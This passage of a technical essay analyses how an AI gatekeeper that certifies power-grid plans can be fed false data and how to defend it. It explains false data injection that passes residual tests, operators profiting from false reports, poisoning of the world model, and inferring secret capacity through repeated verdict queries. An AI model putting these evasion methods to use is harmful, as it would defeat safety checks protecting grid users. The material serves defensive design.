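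Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, showed that the weakness in the table's last row is general. If the grid's condition really changes by some amount c, perfect meters change by Hc. If the *errors* happen to equal Hc, the estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

the same as before. Errors that agree with the network equations look exactly like a real change in the grid, so no choice of threshold can separate them.

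In the longer journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) tested a model grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters. They found that false readings from ten meters were usually enough to give one chosen unknown a false value. They also noted that an intruder would have to alter readings from protected sites and would need the grid's current layout, which changes with every repair and is normally available only in control centres. Experienced staff might also notice something odd.

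Both obstacles could be weaker when the target is a gatekeeper. Its world model contains the grid's current layout, so someone who stole that data could use it to falsify data later. And if the gatekeeper issues verdicts automatically, nobody with experience of the grid looks at the estimate first.

The 2011 article used a linear approximation of the physics, which becomes less accurate on large grids. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, tested the full equations on several model grids and found that residual tests can still miss false readings that are physically consistent with one another.

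### Which readings to protect

In the three-meter example, the test can miss an error only if all three readings move together. Securing one meter so that nobody can change it is therefore enough.

*Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) covers the general case, in which the grid company chooses the unknowns that matter most and then looks for the cheapest set of meters to secure so that no undetectable error can reach any of those unknowns. Protecting every unknown requires securing at least as many meters as there are unknowns. The linear model of the 300-point grid has 299 unknowns, so the company would have to secure at least 299 of the 1,122 meters, or 27%.

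A gatekeeper could start with fewer meters, because each certificate depends on a limited number of quantities. A plan to raise one station's output depends mostly on the lines near that station. But the next plan will depend on other lines, and over a winter the list of meters could grow to cover most of the grid. Much of the early work on choosing meters also relied on the linear model, according to the review *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014). A company would therefore have to check such a list against the full equations.

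### What the gas meter adds

The station's fuel use provides a check on its output from outside the electricity network. If the station turns half the energy in its gas into electricity, it needs 200 MW of gas to produce 100 MW of electricity, and 260 MW of gas to produce 130 MW. The pipeline company's meter shows 200 MW. If the assumed efficiency is off by a few per cent, the true output could be 97 or 103 MW, but not 130 MW.

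Without this check, the gatekeeper might allow a plan to switch off another 30 MW source near the town, because the line appears to carry 30 MW more than it does. The town would then be 30 MW short.

Suppose the gatekeeper adds the fuel-based figure of 100 MW to the calculation as a fourth reading, with a typical error of 3 MW. The best estimate becomes 126 MW and the test raises an alarm, but the fuel reading has the largest residual. The usual procedure would discard it, even though it is the only correct reading, because the three wrong meters outweigh it. The residual test assumes that meters fail independently, but three meters that share a substation and a data link may all fail for one reason. When data from two sectors disagree, refusing the plan until someone investigates is safer than accepting the value that most readings support.

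The gas feed is also another source that someone can falsify, and how much this matters depends on how the gatekeeper uses it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the electricity readings and the gas feed each have an independent 2% chance of being falsified in a given year. If the gatekeeper allows a plan only when the two agree, a false approval requires both to be falsified, which has at most a 0.04% chance of happening that year. However, the gatekeeper will also refuse more plans needlessly, since falsifying either source can now cause a refusal.

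But if the gas feed supplies a fact that nothing else measures, such as the pressure in the pipeline, false gas data can produce a false approval by themselves, and so can false electricity data. The chance that at least one of these happens is about 4%, double the original figure. The same gas feed can include both fuel readings, which serve as a check on the station's output, and pressure readings, which no other source can confirm.

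Some operators secure their end of a feed poorly. In *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, Greig (2026) reports that attackers hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. Many of the devices involved were needlessly connected to the internet and had default passwords or none. Strong security at the gatekeeper would not have made readings from such devices trustworthy.

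### Operators with something to gain

People falsify data for money as well as for sabotage. In *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid*, Mohammad (2018) argues that false readings of line flows could shift local electricity prices in favour of someone who had bid accordingly. An operator could influence prices more easily, because it supplies the data.

Suppose a power company can produce 500 MW at £60 per megawatt-hour and sell it at £100, for a profit of £20,000 an hour. If it reports a fault that removes 100 MW and the shortage raises the price to £130, its profit on the remaining 400 MW is £28,000 an hour. The gatekeeper's data then show less supply, so it refuses more plans, which may keep the price high.

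Overstating supply is more dangerous. A company might receive £10 per megawatt for each hour that it keeps 100 MW of reserve ready, or £150,000 over 50 evenings of three hours each. If the grid company calls on the reserve only once in that time, a company whose station cannot start still profits unless the penalty for failing is at least £150,000. Until that call, the gatekeeper certifies plans that rely on a station that cannot run.

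Figures can be wrong even when nobody lies. A pipeline company that is liable for promising too much gas, but not for promising too little, will leave itself a margin. If it trims its estimate by 10%, the station owners trim theirs by another 10%, and the grid company does the same, the 3,000 MW of gas-fired stations in the example shrink to 2,187 MW. The combined margins remove 813 MW, more than half of the 1,500 MW surplus. A gatekeeper that asked each operator to report its best estimate and the likely error separately could apply one margin at the end.

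Signatures and secure links can't detect a false figure sent by the data's rightful owner. The laws against market manipulation described earlier apply, but investigators usually get involved long after the gatekeeper's verdict. The gatekeeper can act sooner by comparing each operator's past forecasts with what happened and widening the error range for operators that were often wrong. It can also compare reports across sectors. For example, if a power station reports a breakdown while still drawing its usual amount of gas, the gatekeeper has reason to question the report.

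Operators can also withhold data, as the sharing rules for American pipelines allow. The gatekeeper then has to assume the worst about whatever it can no longer observe. This gives a station owner a reason to report, because the grid company will plan without a station that doesn't and pay someone else. A pipeline company may have no such reason, since the grid company has to buy the extra reserve. A power company with several stations might even profit from the shortage caused by withholding data about one of them. Contracts would therefore have to specify which data an operator must send, and how quickly, instead of relying on its self-interest. Operators could also threaten to withhold data to gain leverage over the gatekeeper.

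### When several feeds fail together

Suppose the gas feed and a feed from a telecoms company are each unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for about 32 seconds a year. If half of each feed's downtime comes from the same power cuts, both are down at once for more than four hours a year, about 500 times as long. Those hours also fall during power cuts, when the gatekeeper's decisions are hardest.

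Such a link is likely because gas sensors, telephone masts and data centres all need electricity. When a power cut outlasts the masts' batteries, the gatekeeper loses readings from the district at the same moment as the grid company loses remote control of its switches there.

A second telecoms company helps keep the feeds running only if its equipment has separate power. Contracts with two companies can still rely on the same exchange building, so the map of telecoms links and the hours of backup power listed for each site have to cover the connections that carry the feeds. The gatekeeper should also keep a local copy of this map, since it cannot request one during an outage.

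The system needs a safe fallback for when the gatekeeper cannot approve any new plan, because refusing every plan is not always safe. Blocking a doubtful purchase in a supply chain leaves things as they were, but demand on a grid keeps changing, and during a shortage the existing schedule may be the most dangerous option.

### A controller proved in advance

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis describes such a fallback in a footnote. The main AI is accompanied by a much simpler backup controller, whose only purpose is to bring the system to a safe state. Before each action, the verifier must show that the backup would very likely still be able to do this afterwards. If the proof fails or the verifier runs out of time, the system drops the proposed action and hands control to the backup.

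In the dispatch example, the verifier proves at 16:15 that the next step is safe and that the backup could recover from the state it leads to. At 16:20 no gas data arrives, and the verifier cannot prove the same for the following step. The backup takes over without a new certificate, because the 16:15 proof already covers this handover. If the first state is safe and every permitted step leads to a state the backup can recover from, then by induction the same argument covers every later step.

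This reduces the saving from the pipeline feed but does not eliminate it. In the earlier calculation, the feed let the grid company do without 1,500 MW of reserve. If the feed can disappear, the backup has to cover the same loss of gas without the feed. But the last pressure reading still guarantees gas for a known time. If that time is 30 minutes, the company needs 1,500 MW that can start within 30 minutes, which is cheaper than keeping the same amount running.

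The backup can also lack data. A backup that has to know which stations still have gas, or has to open switches by telephone link, may fail in the same power cut that stopped the feed. The best backup actions use local measurements and on-site equipment. For example, a battery can measure the grid's frequency at any socket, without an outside feed, and supply power whenever the frequency drops. A battery with one hour of energy gives only an hour's protection, so the proof has to cover what happens after that.

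If the safe state involves disconnecting customers, the backup also needs the current list of circuits that serve gas equipment. With an old list, it could automatically cut power to that equipment, as grid operators mistakenly did in Texas in 2021.

If the readings at 16:15 were false, however, the proof about the backup also started from the wrong state, and the main AI and its fallback can fail together. Run-time monitoring might detect the mismatch. Ammann's 2026 thesis describes it as defence in depth, an additional layer of protection. It cannot replace a secure source for the few readings the backup's proof depends on.

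### What governments advise

No official guidance appears to cover gatekeepers that take data from several sectors. In *Digital twins* (2024), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had no guidance specific to digital twins and referred designers to its advice on data, cloud services and AI. TransiT's *Cybersecurity research on digital twins lacks real world organisational insight study warns* reports that existing standards still do not adequately address the risks of digital twins, although Britain is starting to connect those for transport and energy.

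The closest guidance is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries wrote. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and covers any AI used with this technology, so applying it to a gatekeeper takes some interpretation.

The agencies prefer designs in which an operator pushes data out of its control network, ideally through a one-way connection, and the AI has no standing access to that network. An intruder who takes over the gatekeeper then cannot use the feed to reach the pipeline's controls, but false readings can still flow out. The gatekeeper also cannot request a second measurement from a suspicious gauge, so the pipeline company should send overlapping readings from the start. The gatekeeper's verdict has to travel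 into the grid company's control network, and that connection needs the strongest protection.

CISA and its partners recommend checking AI output against other sensors, including human senses, and setting thresholds at which a system returns to ordinary automation or manual control. They also want people involved in critical decisions. A person who had to confirm every five-minute verdict would face 288 a day and would probably soon approve them by habit. It makes more sense to send people only the cases where feeds disagree, provided these are rare. CISA and its partners also warn that frequent false alarms distract staff and can lead to further mistakes.

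It also advises strongly against letting large language models make safety decisions about physical equipment. A gatekeeper can largely follow this advice, because its proof checker is a conventional program. But if a language model converted a pipeline company's written notices into numbers for the world model, an invented figure could become a premise of the proof, and the proof checker could not detect it.

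Physical consistency across sectors is a better test for tampering than the speed of a change in the data. NSA suggests that slow changes in an AI system's data or performance are more likely to be natural drift and that abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack, but abrupt changes on a power grid are often real. PJM lost 1,400 MW of generation within five minutes during Winter Storm Elliott, and a gatekeeper that treated such a drop as tampering would ignore the emergency. A patient intruder could also change readings slowly enough to resemble drift.

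Newer guidance assumes that intruders may already be inside a network and calls for continuous checks on users, devices and messages. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* notes that older industrial equipment may not support these controls. If a gauge cannot sign its own readings, the operator can put a device beside it to sign them, which leaves only a short stretch of cable unprotected.

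The gatekeeper itself may also become unavailable. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes attacks that use up an organisation's quota with an AI provider, and the agencies tell operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual fallbacks ready. If a gatekeeper rented its proof-finding AI from an AI provider, such an attack would make the gatekeeper run out of time and hand over to the backup, even if its data were perfect.

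Operators may not be able to sustain manual control for the length of a serious failure. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), an industry coalition cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents thought their organisation could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Reliance on AI may reduce that share, since staff lose skills they do not use. An operator that plans to fall back on manual control should practise it for as long as it might be needed.

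### False data that become part of the model

Robotics researchers have begun to study what happens when someone corrupts a world model that serves as a safety check. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one result as a "predictive safety illusion", in which the model confidently predicts that a dangerous action is safe, and people or machines trust it because it is the safety check. The paper also notes that a small error in the starting state can grow as a model predicts further ahead, and that a series of steps can be unsafe even if each one looks safe alone.

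Their survey covers robots and vehicles whose world models are mostly neural networks. A gatekeeper like the one Dalrymple proposed has a model that people can read and audit, so a hidden flaw in the model's physics should be easier to find, but the gatekeeper is no better protected against a false starting state. The survey's point about long predictions also applies to this gatekeeper, and is another reason to certify short periods.

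Liu, Chen and colleagues also describe a slower danger, in which a system stores the results of an attack as genuine experience and learns from them. This could happen to a gatekeeper that uses the fuel check. The station really produces 100 MW from 200 MW of gas, an efficiency of 50%. Suppose the false readings of 130 MW go unnoticed and make up half of the archived data that engineers next use to update the model. The fitted efficiency rises to 57.5%, which is plausible for a modern gas-fired station. The model then predicts 115 MW from the same amount of gas, and the gap that should expose the false readings shrinks from 30 MW to 15 MW.

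The survey's defences include tracking where data came from, stating the uncertainty of predictions, and auditing feedback before a system learns from it. For the grid company, auditing could mean keeping readings out of the archive when two sectors disagree, until somebody finds out why. It could also mean setting some values by physical test instead of fitting them to the feeds. For example, an engineer could measure the station's efficiency on site once a year, and nobody could change that number by falsifying a feed.

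## Designs that use less data or leave it with its owner

A gatekeeper can often reach the same verdict with less data than an operator could send, or without holding the data at all. If it can establish without pressure readings that the power stations will have gas, it doesn't need to store those readings, and nobody can steal them from its archive.

Researchers developed most of these methods for other purposes, such as designing grid controllers, measuring banks' risks and publishing grid data for research, so the size of their drawbacks for a gatekeeper is partly an estimate.

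### Assuming the worst

The gatekeeper needs no feed if it uses a conservative bound, assuming the worst about everything it cannot observe. In the reserve example, that meant treating 3,000 MW of gas-fired stations as lost. Using the bound causes no delay, and the pipeline company reveals nothing about today's pressure.

The gatekeeper still needs data on which stations depend on the pipeline and how much they produce. These facts change slowly, and they would also interest a saboteur. The bound must also be accurate, and the documented temperature limits of many American power stations are not.

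The reserve needed to cover the worst case rises quickly with the number of things the gatekeeper cannot see. If ten suppliers might each fail to deliver 300 MW, the worst case is a loss of 3,000 MW. Suppose that, based on old records, each fails on one evening in 100, independently of the others. Then 900 MW of reserve, enough for three failures, would fall short on only about two evenings in a million. Archived data can therefore replace much of a live feed in ordinary weather, but the 900 MW figure is unreliable in a storm because the failures are no longer independent.

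An experiment on a model grid gives some idea of how much a proven bound can overstate the danger. Wooding, Lavaei and Soudjani (2023), in *Formal Control of New England 39-Bus Test System*, could not design a controller for the full nine-variable model of one area, so they simplified it to three variables and allowed for the largest error this could cause. They proved a limit of 0.10 Hz, a large part of the 0.35 Hz by which they were willing to let the frequency fall, but the largest error in their simulations was 0.054 Hz. They left the details out to save computation, but a gatekeeper that lacks a neighbour's details would need a similar buffer.

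### Promises in place of readings

In a contract, an operator promises how its system will behave at the boundary and keeps its internal data private. For example, at 16:00 the pipeline company might promise a gas pressure of at least 50 bar at each power station until 20:00. The gatekeeper adds this promise to the premises of its proof and certifies only plans that end by 20:00. A gauge at each station's gas inlet shows whether the company is keeping its promise, so nobody needs readings from inside the pipeline.

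The company cannot promise this unconditionally, because its compressors may need electricity and the stations must not draw more gas than agreed. Engineers call such conditions assumptions and the promise a guarantee. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, which ARIA helped to fund, set out the two statements that someone has to prove about each system:

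φ(s) ∧ α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s))

Here s is the pipeline's internal state and i is what reaches it from outside, such as electricity. φ picks out the safe states, α the acceptable inputs and γ the acceptable outputs. The function u gives the next state and v gives what outsiders can observe. The first line means that a pipeline in a safe state stays in one at the next step if the electricity arrives. The second means that a pipeline in a safe state delivers at least 50 bar. Only α and γ have to leave the company, and an auditor can check the proof on its premises.

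The grid company's contract mirrors this one. It assumes 50 bar of gas and guarantees electricity to the compressors. Each guarantee depends on the other only at an earlier step, which keeps the argument from being circular. If both systems start in safe states, both guarantees hold now. Each system's output is then an acceptable input for the other, so both are safe at the next step, and so on. The argument would fail if each guarantee depended on the other at the same instant. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) also uses contracts to avoid circular reasoning.

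According to Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020), writing a workable set of contracts is much harder than using one, especially when every system may affect every other. Their method, presented in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, is for linear systems with weak links between them. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) describes software that refines the terms step by step until each part can meet its specification. The test cases include a small direct-current grid, but a contract between a gas network and a national grid would be far larger.

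Wooding and colleagues also tested contracts between the three areas of their grid. When they removed 100 MW from each area at the same time, every area stayed within its limits, although each controller took account only of its own area. Designing one controller took 77 minutes, which is acceptable for work that engineers do in advance. Two areas could limit the fall in frequency to 0.35 Hz, but the third could limit it only to 0.6 Hz, so 0.6 Hz was the best guarantee for the grid as a whole. The method also assumed that all three frequencies stay close together. If they don't, the guarantees that rely on this assumption no longer hold.

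### Which cascades the promises miss

Suppose a plan relies on ten operators, and each has at most a 0.1% chance of breaking its promise on any given day. The chance that at least one of them does so that day is at most 1%, whether or not the failures are connected. That limit is about four in 10,000 per hour, or four times what the specification in the dispatch example allows. The grid company could insist on more reliable promises, or require every plan to still work if any one operator breaks its promise.

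Surviving one broken promise may not be enough if the operators' failures are linked. With ten operators that each keep their promise on 99.9% of days, two or more will break their promises on the same day about once in 61 years if failures are independent. If failures always come in pairs, this could happen once in 200 days. The operators' separate contracts would show the same reliability figures in both cases.

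Several promises can fail at once in a severe frost. A power cut can also release the pipeline company from its promise, which was conditional on electricity for the compressors. The gatekeeper would then lose the guarantee just when it needed it.

Other cascades spread through something that no contract mentions. Contracts about megawatts would not have covered the rising voltage that brought down the Iberian grid. Two operators also can't write a contract about a dependency they don't know they have, such as their reliance on the same telephone exchange. Contracts therefore reduce the need for live readings but make a good map of dependencies more important.

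These promises also reveal information. If the pipeline company lowers the pressure it promises from 50 bar to 40 at 16:01, everyone who receives the new terms learns that something has gone wrong.

### Adding up figures that nobody shows

Sometimes the gatekeeper needs only a total, such as the spare capacity of several competing power companies. Secure multiparty computation lets organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their figures. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) describes a simple version for sums.

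Companies A, B and C have 120, 250 and 330 MW to spare. Each privately gives each of the others a random number between 0 and 9,999. A gives 4,100 to B and 7,600 to C, B gives 2,900 to A and 5,300 to C, and C gives 6,500 to A and 1,700 to B. Each company then adds the random numbers it received to its secret megawatt figure and subtracts those it gave. It publishes the result modulo 10,000, which means adding or subtracting 10,000 until the number lies between 0 and 9,999.

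| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret spare capacity (MW) | 120 | 250 | 330 |
| Random numbers received | 9,400 | 5,800 | 12,900 |
| Random numbers given | 11,700 | 8,200 | 8,200 |
| Published number | 7,820 | 7,850 | 5,030 |

The published numbers add up to 20,700, or 700 modulo 10,000, which is the true total. Each random number was added once and subtracted once, so they all cancelled. A's published 7,820 reveals nothing on its own, because other random numbers could just as easily have produced any other value.

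Abbe, Khandani and Lo designed their protocol with the 2007–2009 financial crisis in mind. Before 2010, even firms as important as AIG and Lehman Brothers did not have to tell any American regulator how much they had borrowed relative to their capital. The firms regarded such figures as trade secrets, but an industry total could have served as a warning. The researchers tested the protocol on the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010, and it reproduced the combined total exactly. The calculation would be very fast even with several thousand participants. Because the loan figures were already public, the test showed that the arithmetic works but not whether banks would join.

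The same sum could work for power companies, with some limits. Secrecy is guaranteed only if everyone follows the protocol and nobody colludes. If B and C share their figures with each other, they can subtract them from the total and learn A's. Comparing two totals can also reveal a company's figure. If A leaves the group and the total falls from 700 to 580 MW, A's figure was 120 MW. And if C's connection fails after the companies exchange random numbers, those numbers no longer cancel, so A and B have to start again, which they may not have time to do in a power cut.

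A total is also too little information for many plans, because 700 MW is no use on the wrong side of a power line that is already at capacity. For those plans, the gatekeeper would need to calculate the flow on each line without seeing the inputs. *Privacy-Preserving Power Flow Analysis via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2024) reports a test of this on a small local grid with 39 participants who both use and produce electricity. The calculation took about two minutes, or at least 70 minutes including the time needed to prepare shared random numbers.

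The preparation does not depend on the readings, so participants can do it in advance. To have a fresh set ready for every five-minute step, they would need to keep about 14 preparations running in parallel. A dealer could hand out the random numbers instead, but every participant would have to trust the dealer. A national grid has thousands of connection points, and a safety proof requires more than one flow calculation. For now, secure computation is much better suited to calculating totals than to doing all of a gatekeeper's work.

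### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one participant from a published result, including someone who already knows everything about the others. A randomised procedure M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one participant's entry, and for any set of results O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O].

A small ε means strong privacy, because the two data sets then produce almost the same results with almost the same probabilities.

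The usual way to achieve this for a number is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale, the average size of the noise, has to be Δ/ε, where Δ is the most one participant can change the true answer.

Suppose a distribution company sends the gatekeeper a district's total demand and wants to hide whether a 50 MW factory is running. With Δ = 50 MW and ε = 0.5, the noise has a scale of 100 MW. Any reported total is at most about 1.65 times as likely with the factory running as with it stopped. The noise exceeds 300 MW in about one reading in 20, and a safety proof has to allow for even rarer errors. To keep the chance of underestimating demand below one in 10,000, the gatekeeper would have to add a margin of about 850 MW.

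Repeated readings make this much worse because, under basic composition, their ε values add up. If the company wants ε to stay at 0.5 for a whole day of 288 readings, each reading may use only 0.5/288, and the scale rises to 28,800 MW, nearly three times the 10,000 MW that the whole grid uses in the dispatch example.

Better methods recover part of the lost accuracy:

- *A slightly weaker promise.* If the company accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the privacy guarantee fails, it can use bell-shaped noise, which grows with the square root of the number of readings. The standard deviation is then about 9,000 MW, compared with about 41,000 MW for the Laplace noise.
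- *Fewer readings.* Fioretto and Van Hentenryck (2018), in *OptStream*, add noise to a few well-chosen readings, fill in the rest by interpolation, and then adjust the curve to fit noisy totals for parts of the day. On a year of half-hourly demand from 12 French regions, this cut the error at least tenfold compared with earlier methods. With their settings of ten readings and a third of ε for this step, the scale in the factory example would be 3,000 MW before the final adjustment.
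- *Hiding less.* The company could protect each reading separately and keep the scale at 100 MW. But the noise mostly cancels over a day, leaving a typical error of about 8 MW in the daily average, so anyone could see that the factory had been closed since morning.

All three leave too much noise for live dispatch. OptStream also releases its data in batches, which were a day long in the French test. Such batches are fine for building a world model but useless for setting the present state.

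Noise can also protect a map of the power grid. *Differential Privacy for Power Grid Obfuscation* (Fioretto, Mak and Van Hentenryck, 2019) presents a way for grid companies to publish realistic networks for research without revealing the true electrical properties of their lines. Adding noise alone often produced a grid that could not work. At a moderate level of protection, 80% of the noisy versions of a 30-point grid could still carry the required power, but none of the versions of a 39-point grid could. At stronger levels, every test grid failed. The method therefore adds a repair step that looks for the nearest set of line properties that gives a working grid with almost the same running costs. This step succeeded in all but one case and took less than a minute.

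The researchers then simulated an attacker who disables the lines that carry the most power. With the true map, destroying 5% of the lines in the 39-point grid prevented almost any recovery of supply. With the altered map, the damage came close to that of a random attack as the protection grew stronger. The protection weakened when they required the altered map to match the real grid at many levels of demand. With seven or more levels, an attacker using the altered map chose up to 90% of the same lines as one using the true map.

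A gatekeeper needs a map that is right at every level of demand, and that requirement weakened the protection. *Differentially Private Obfuscation of Power Grid Dynamics* (Wu and Dvorkin, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in models of how a 30-point grid's frequency responds to disturbances. Stricter privacy made the models less faithful, although a repair step helped considerably. Altered maps are suitable for developing and testing a gatekeeper, but a proof about an altered map does not cover the real grid.

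*Differential Privacy for Stackelberg Games* (Fioretto, Mitridati and Van Hentenryck, 2020) reports the test closest to a gatekeeper's problem. It simulated a day-ahead schedule for power stations in the north-eastern United States that takes gas prices into account. The gas market had to share data on its customers' demand without revealing the true figures. At the strongest privacy setting, which hid changes of up to 1,000 megawatt-hours, adding noise alone left only 4% of 1,260 cases solvable, and costs in those cases were wrong by 52%. A repair step raised the solvable share to 91% and cut the cost error to 0.23%. Preparing the private data took under 30 seconds.

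This is good evidence that two sectors can plan together without exchanging customers' true demand. It is weaker evidence for safety, because the researchers confirmed only that the gas network could serve the altered demand, and a gatekeeper has to know that the network can serve the real demand.

### Sealed processors and proofs about secrets

Protected hardware, also called confidential computing, would let the gatekeeper use exact readings that even the gatekeeper's owner cannot see. Part of a processor is sealed off from the rest of the computer. The processor first produces a signed statement of which program is running in the sealed part. The pipeline company checks that this is the agreed gatekeeper program, then sends its readings encrypted. The sealed part decrypts them, calculates the verdict and releases only the verdict.

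Protected hardware runs the calculation at close to normal speed, so it is the most practical way to hide exact data from the gatekeeper's owner within a five-minute step. It also helps with a weakness of ordinary encryption, because the keys can be in constant use without any administrator having access to them. But every operator has to trust the chip and its maker. In 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract secrets from Intel's sealed areas. One flaw of that kind could expose all the operators' data at once, so protected hardware still carries some of the risk of pooling data.

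A zero-knowledge proof lets the data's owner show that a statement about the readings is true without sending them or revealing anything else. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) lists three properties the proof must have: a true statement passes, a false one fails except with negligible probability, and the proof reveals nothing about the secret data behind the statement.

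The pipeline company could use one to back up its contract. It would run an agreed simulation on its own readings, produce a proof that the result was at least 50 bar for four hours, and send the gatekeeper only the proof. After refusing a competitor's plan, the grid company could use one to show that the gatekeeper had applied the published rules, without revealing the rivals' data it had used. That would ease the fear that a grid company might tune its gatekeeper to refuse competitors more often.

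The main drawback is computing time. *zkStruDul* (2025) explains that if a program's next step depends on secret data, the proof has to include every branch the program might have taken. If a simulated compressor can run in five modes, the proof would have to include all five, because skipping four would reveal which one was in use. A pipeline simulation contains many such choices and may not finish within five minutes, though a four-hour promise leaves more time.

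The proof software must also be correct. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) warns that one bug in a component, such as a wrong rule for multiplication, silently invalidates every proof the system produces. The paper's project used AI to write machine-checked proofs about such components, and the same approach could strengthen a gatekeeper's tools.

ARIA regards both technologies as unfinished for this purpose. Ammann's 2026 thesis names zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing as relevant to sharing certificates without exposing sensitive information, but adds that adapting them to the size and type of problem needs further work. It also asks how a recipient can know that a proof is about the system in question, which is harder to establish when the details are secret. The pipeline company's proof, for example, might be valid for last year's layout.

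### Labels on every field

In a distributed exchange, each operator keeps its own data and supplies it on request. The gatekeeper requests the fields it needs, uses them for one verdict and then deletes them, so no central archive builds up.

*Securing the Digital Twin* (Bailey, 2023) describes a design that uses labels to control who receives which data. It is for Britain's National Digital Twin programme, which aims to connect computer models of infrastructure. Owners label their data before it enters the platform, if necessary down to a single field or a link between two items. When someone requests data, the platform compares the labels with that person's employer, nationality and security clearance, and releases only what that person may see. The labels stay with the data, and owners can check who has used the data. Bailey was chief technology officer of a company building such a platform,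 and describes requirements, not test results.

For the compressor fault, the pressure reading could carry a label that lets the grid company's gatekeeper read it, bars marketing staff and requires deletion after an hour. A label on a hospital's supply route might limit access to people with a security clearance. CReDo's filtered maps worked similarly. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn’t Have to Break Things* argues for controls that go further and also weigh the purpose and circumstances of each request. OpenMined promotes such technology, but it points out that CISA and its partners, in their guidance, also tell operators to limit the sensitive data they expose to AI models, especially models that someone else hosts.

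Asking many operators at once makes the gatekeeper less reliable. If each of 20 operators is independently unavailable 0.1% of the time, about 2% of requests will be missing at least one answer. An intruder who takes over the gatekeeper can also make requests in its name, but would get only the data the labels allow the gatekeeper to receive, and only from then on. This is better than having an archive stolen.

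Labels are harder to apply to results. A common rule gives a result the strictest label of any of its inputs. If a verdict depends on one secret field, nobody without clearance can see the verdict, including the power company that asked for it. The exchange would have to make an exception for verdicts, even though verdicts can reveal their inputs.

### What verdicts give away

Secure computation, protected hardware and zero-knowledge proofs hide the inputs to a calculation, but somebody has to see the output. Suppose a power company wants to know how much spare capacity its neighbours have left on a shared line. It knows only that the figure is between 0 and 1,024 MW, and the gatekeeper allows any plan that fits within the spare capacity.

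The company asks to add 512 MW. If the gatekeeper allows it, the spare capacity is at least 512 MW, so the company next asks for 768. If the gatekeeper refuses, the company asks for 256. Each answer halves the range, and since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten answers locate the spare capacity to within 1 MW. At one request every five minutes, this takes less than an hour. On a real grid, the spare capacity changes during the search and a refusal can have other causes, so the result would be less precise.

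The obvious defence is to limit requests. With four requests a day, the company can narrow the range only to 64 MW, but five companies that share their answers can make 20 a day between them. The limit also costs honest users money. A company that wants to run the largest plan the line can take will stop about 32 MW short on average, losing £3,200 an hour if electricity sells for £100 per megawatt-hour.

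Coarser answers protect better against collusion. The gatekeeper could round the spare capacity down to a multiple of 128 MW before comparing it with a plan. Repeated requests would then reveal only which 128 MW band the figure is in, as long as the figure doesn't change. Rounding down is safe, but it leaves an average of 64 MW unused, worth £6,400 an hour. The gatekeeper must also round the neighbours' figure before adding the company's own output. Otherwise the company could change its output 1 MW at a time until the verdict changed, and work out the exact figure.

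A third option is to make requests binding, so that a company has to carry out any plan the gatekeeper allows. In the search above, every allowed request would commit the company to producing that power. Honest companies could no longer explore alternatives, which is one of the main uses of a planning tool.

A gatekeeper could also add noise with a method for yes-or-no answers that Fioretto and Van Hentenryck use within OptStream. The method adds noise to the threshold and to each comparison. The amount depends on how many answers of the rarer kind it gives, not on the number of requests, and a gatekeeper could treat refusals as the rarer kind. But with Δ = 50 MW, ε = 0.5 and a single refusal, the noise scales are 200 MW for the threshold and 400 MW for each comparison. To keep the chance of noise approving an unsafe plan to at most 1 in 10,000, the gatekeeper would need a margin of about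 3,500 MW, which makes the method unusable for a grid with 1,500 MW to spare.

None of these defences hides a change in conditions. If a plan passes at 15:55 and the same plan fails at 16:05, the company knows something happened in between. Even if only the grid company sees the verdicts, other traders may notice it buying 500 MW of reserve. The most effective protection is to give verdicts to as few organisations as possible and publish news of a fault quickly.

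### Hidden data can still be false

A frozen gauge gives a wrong reading whether or not the reading is encrypted. Protected hardware still calculates correctly with that reading, and a zero-knowledge proof about it is still valid. Secrecy can make such errors harder to find, because the gatekeeper can no longer compare the readings itself.

Suppose A reports 420 MW to spare in the secure sum instead of 120. The total becomes 1,000 MW, and neither the gatekeeper nor the other companies can tell whose figure is wrong. Abbe and colleagues accept that their protocol does not make inputs truthful, and they want to keep inspections and penalties. They also argue that privacy removes a bank's main reason to lie. That argument is less convincing for power companies, which can profit directly from false reports.

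Some checks can work on hidden data. A could attach a zero-knowledge proof that its figure does not exceed its station's capacity. That would expose a claim of 620 MW from a 500 MW station, but not a false claim of 420 MW. The gatekeeper could also compare the station's output with its fuel use inside protected hardware and reveal only whether the two are consistent. Each company could also seal its figure cryptographically on the day and open it later for an auditor. The audit would come too late for that evening's verdict, but expecting one would discourage companies from lying.

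Where the table gives no measured figure, the delay is an estimate for a gatekeeper that works in five-minute steps.

| Design | What it hides | From whom | Delay | What it cannot do |
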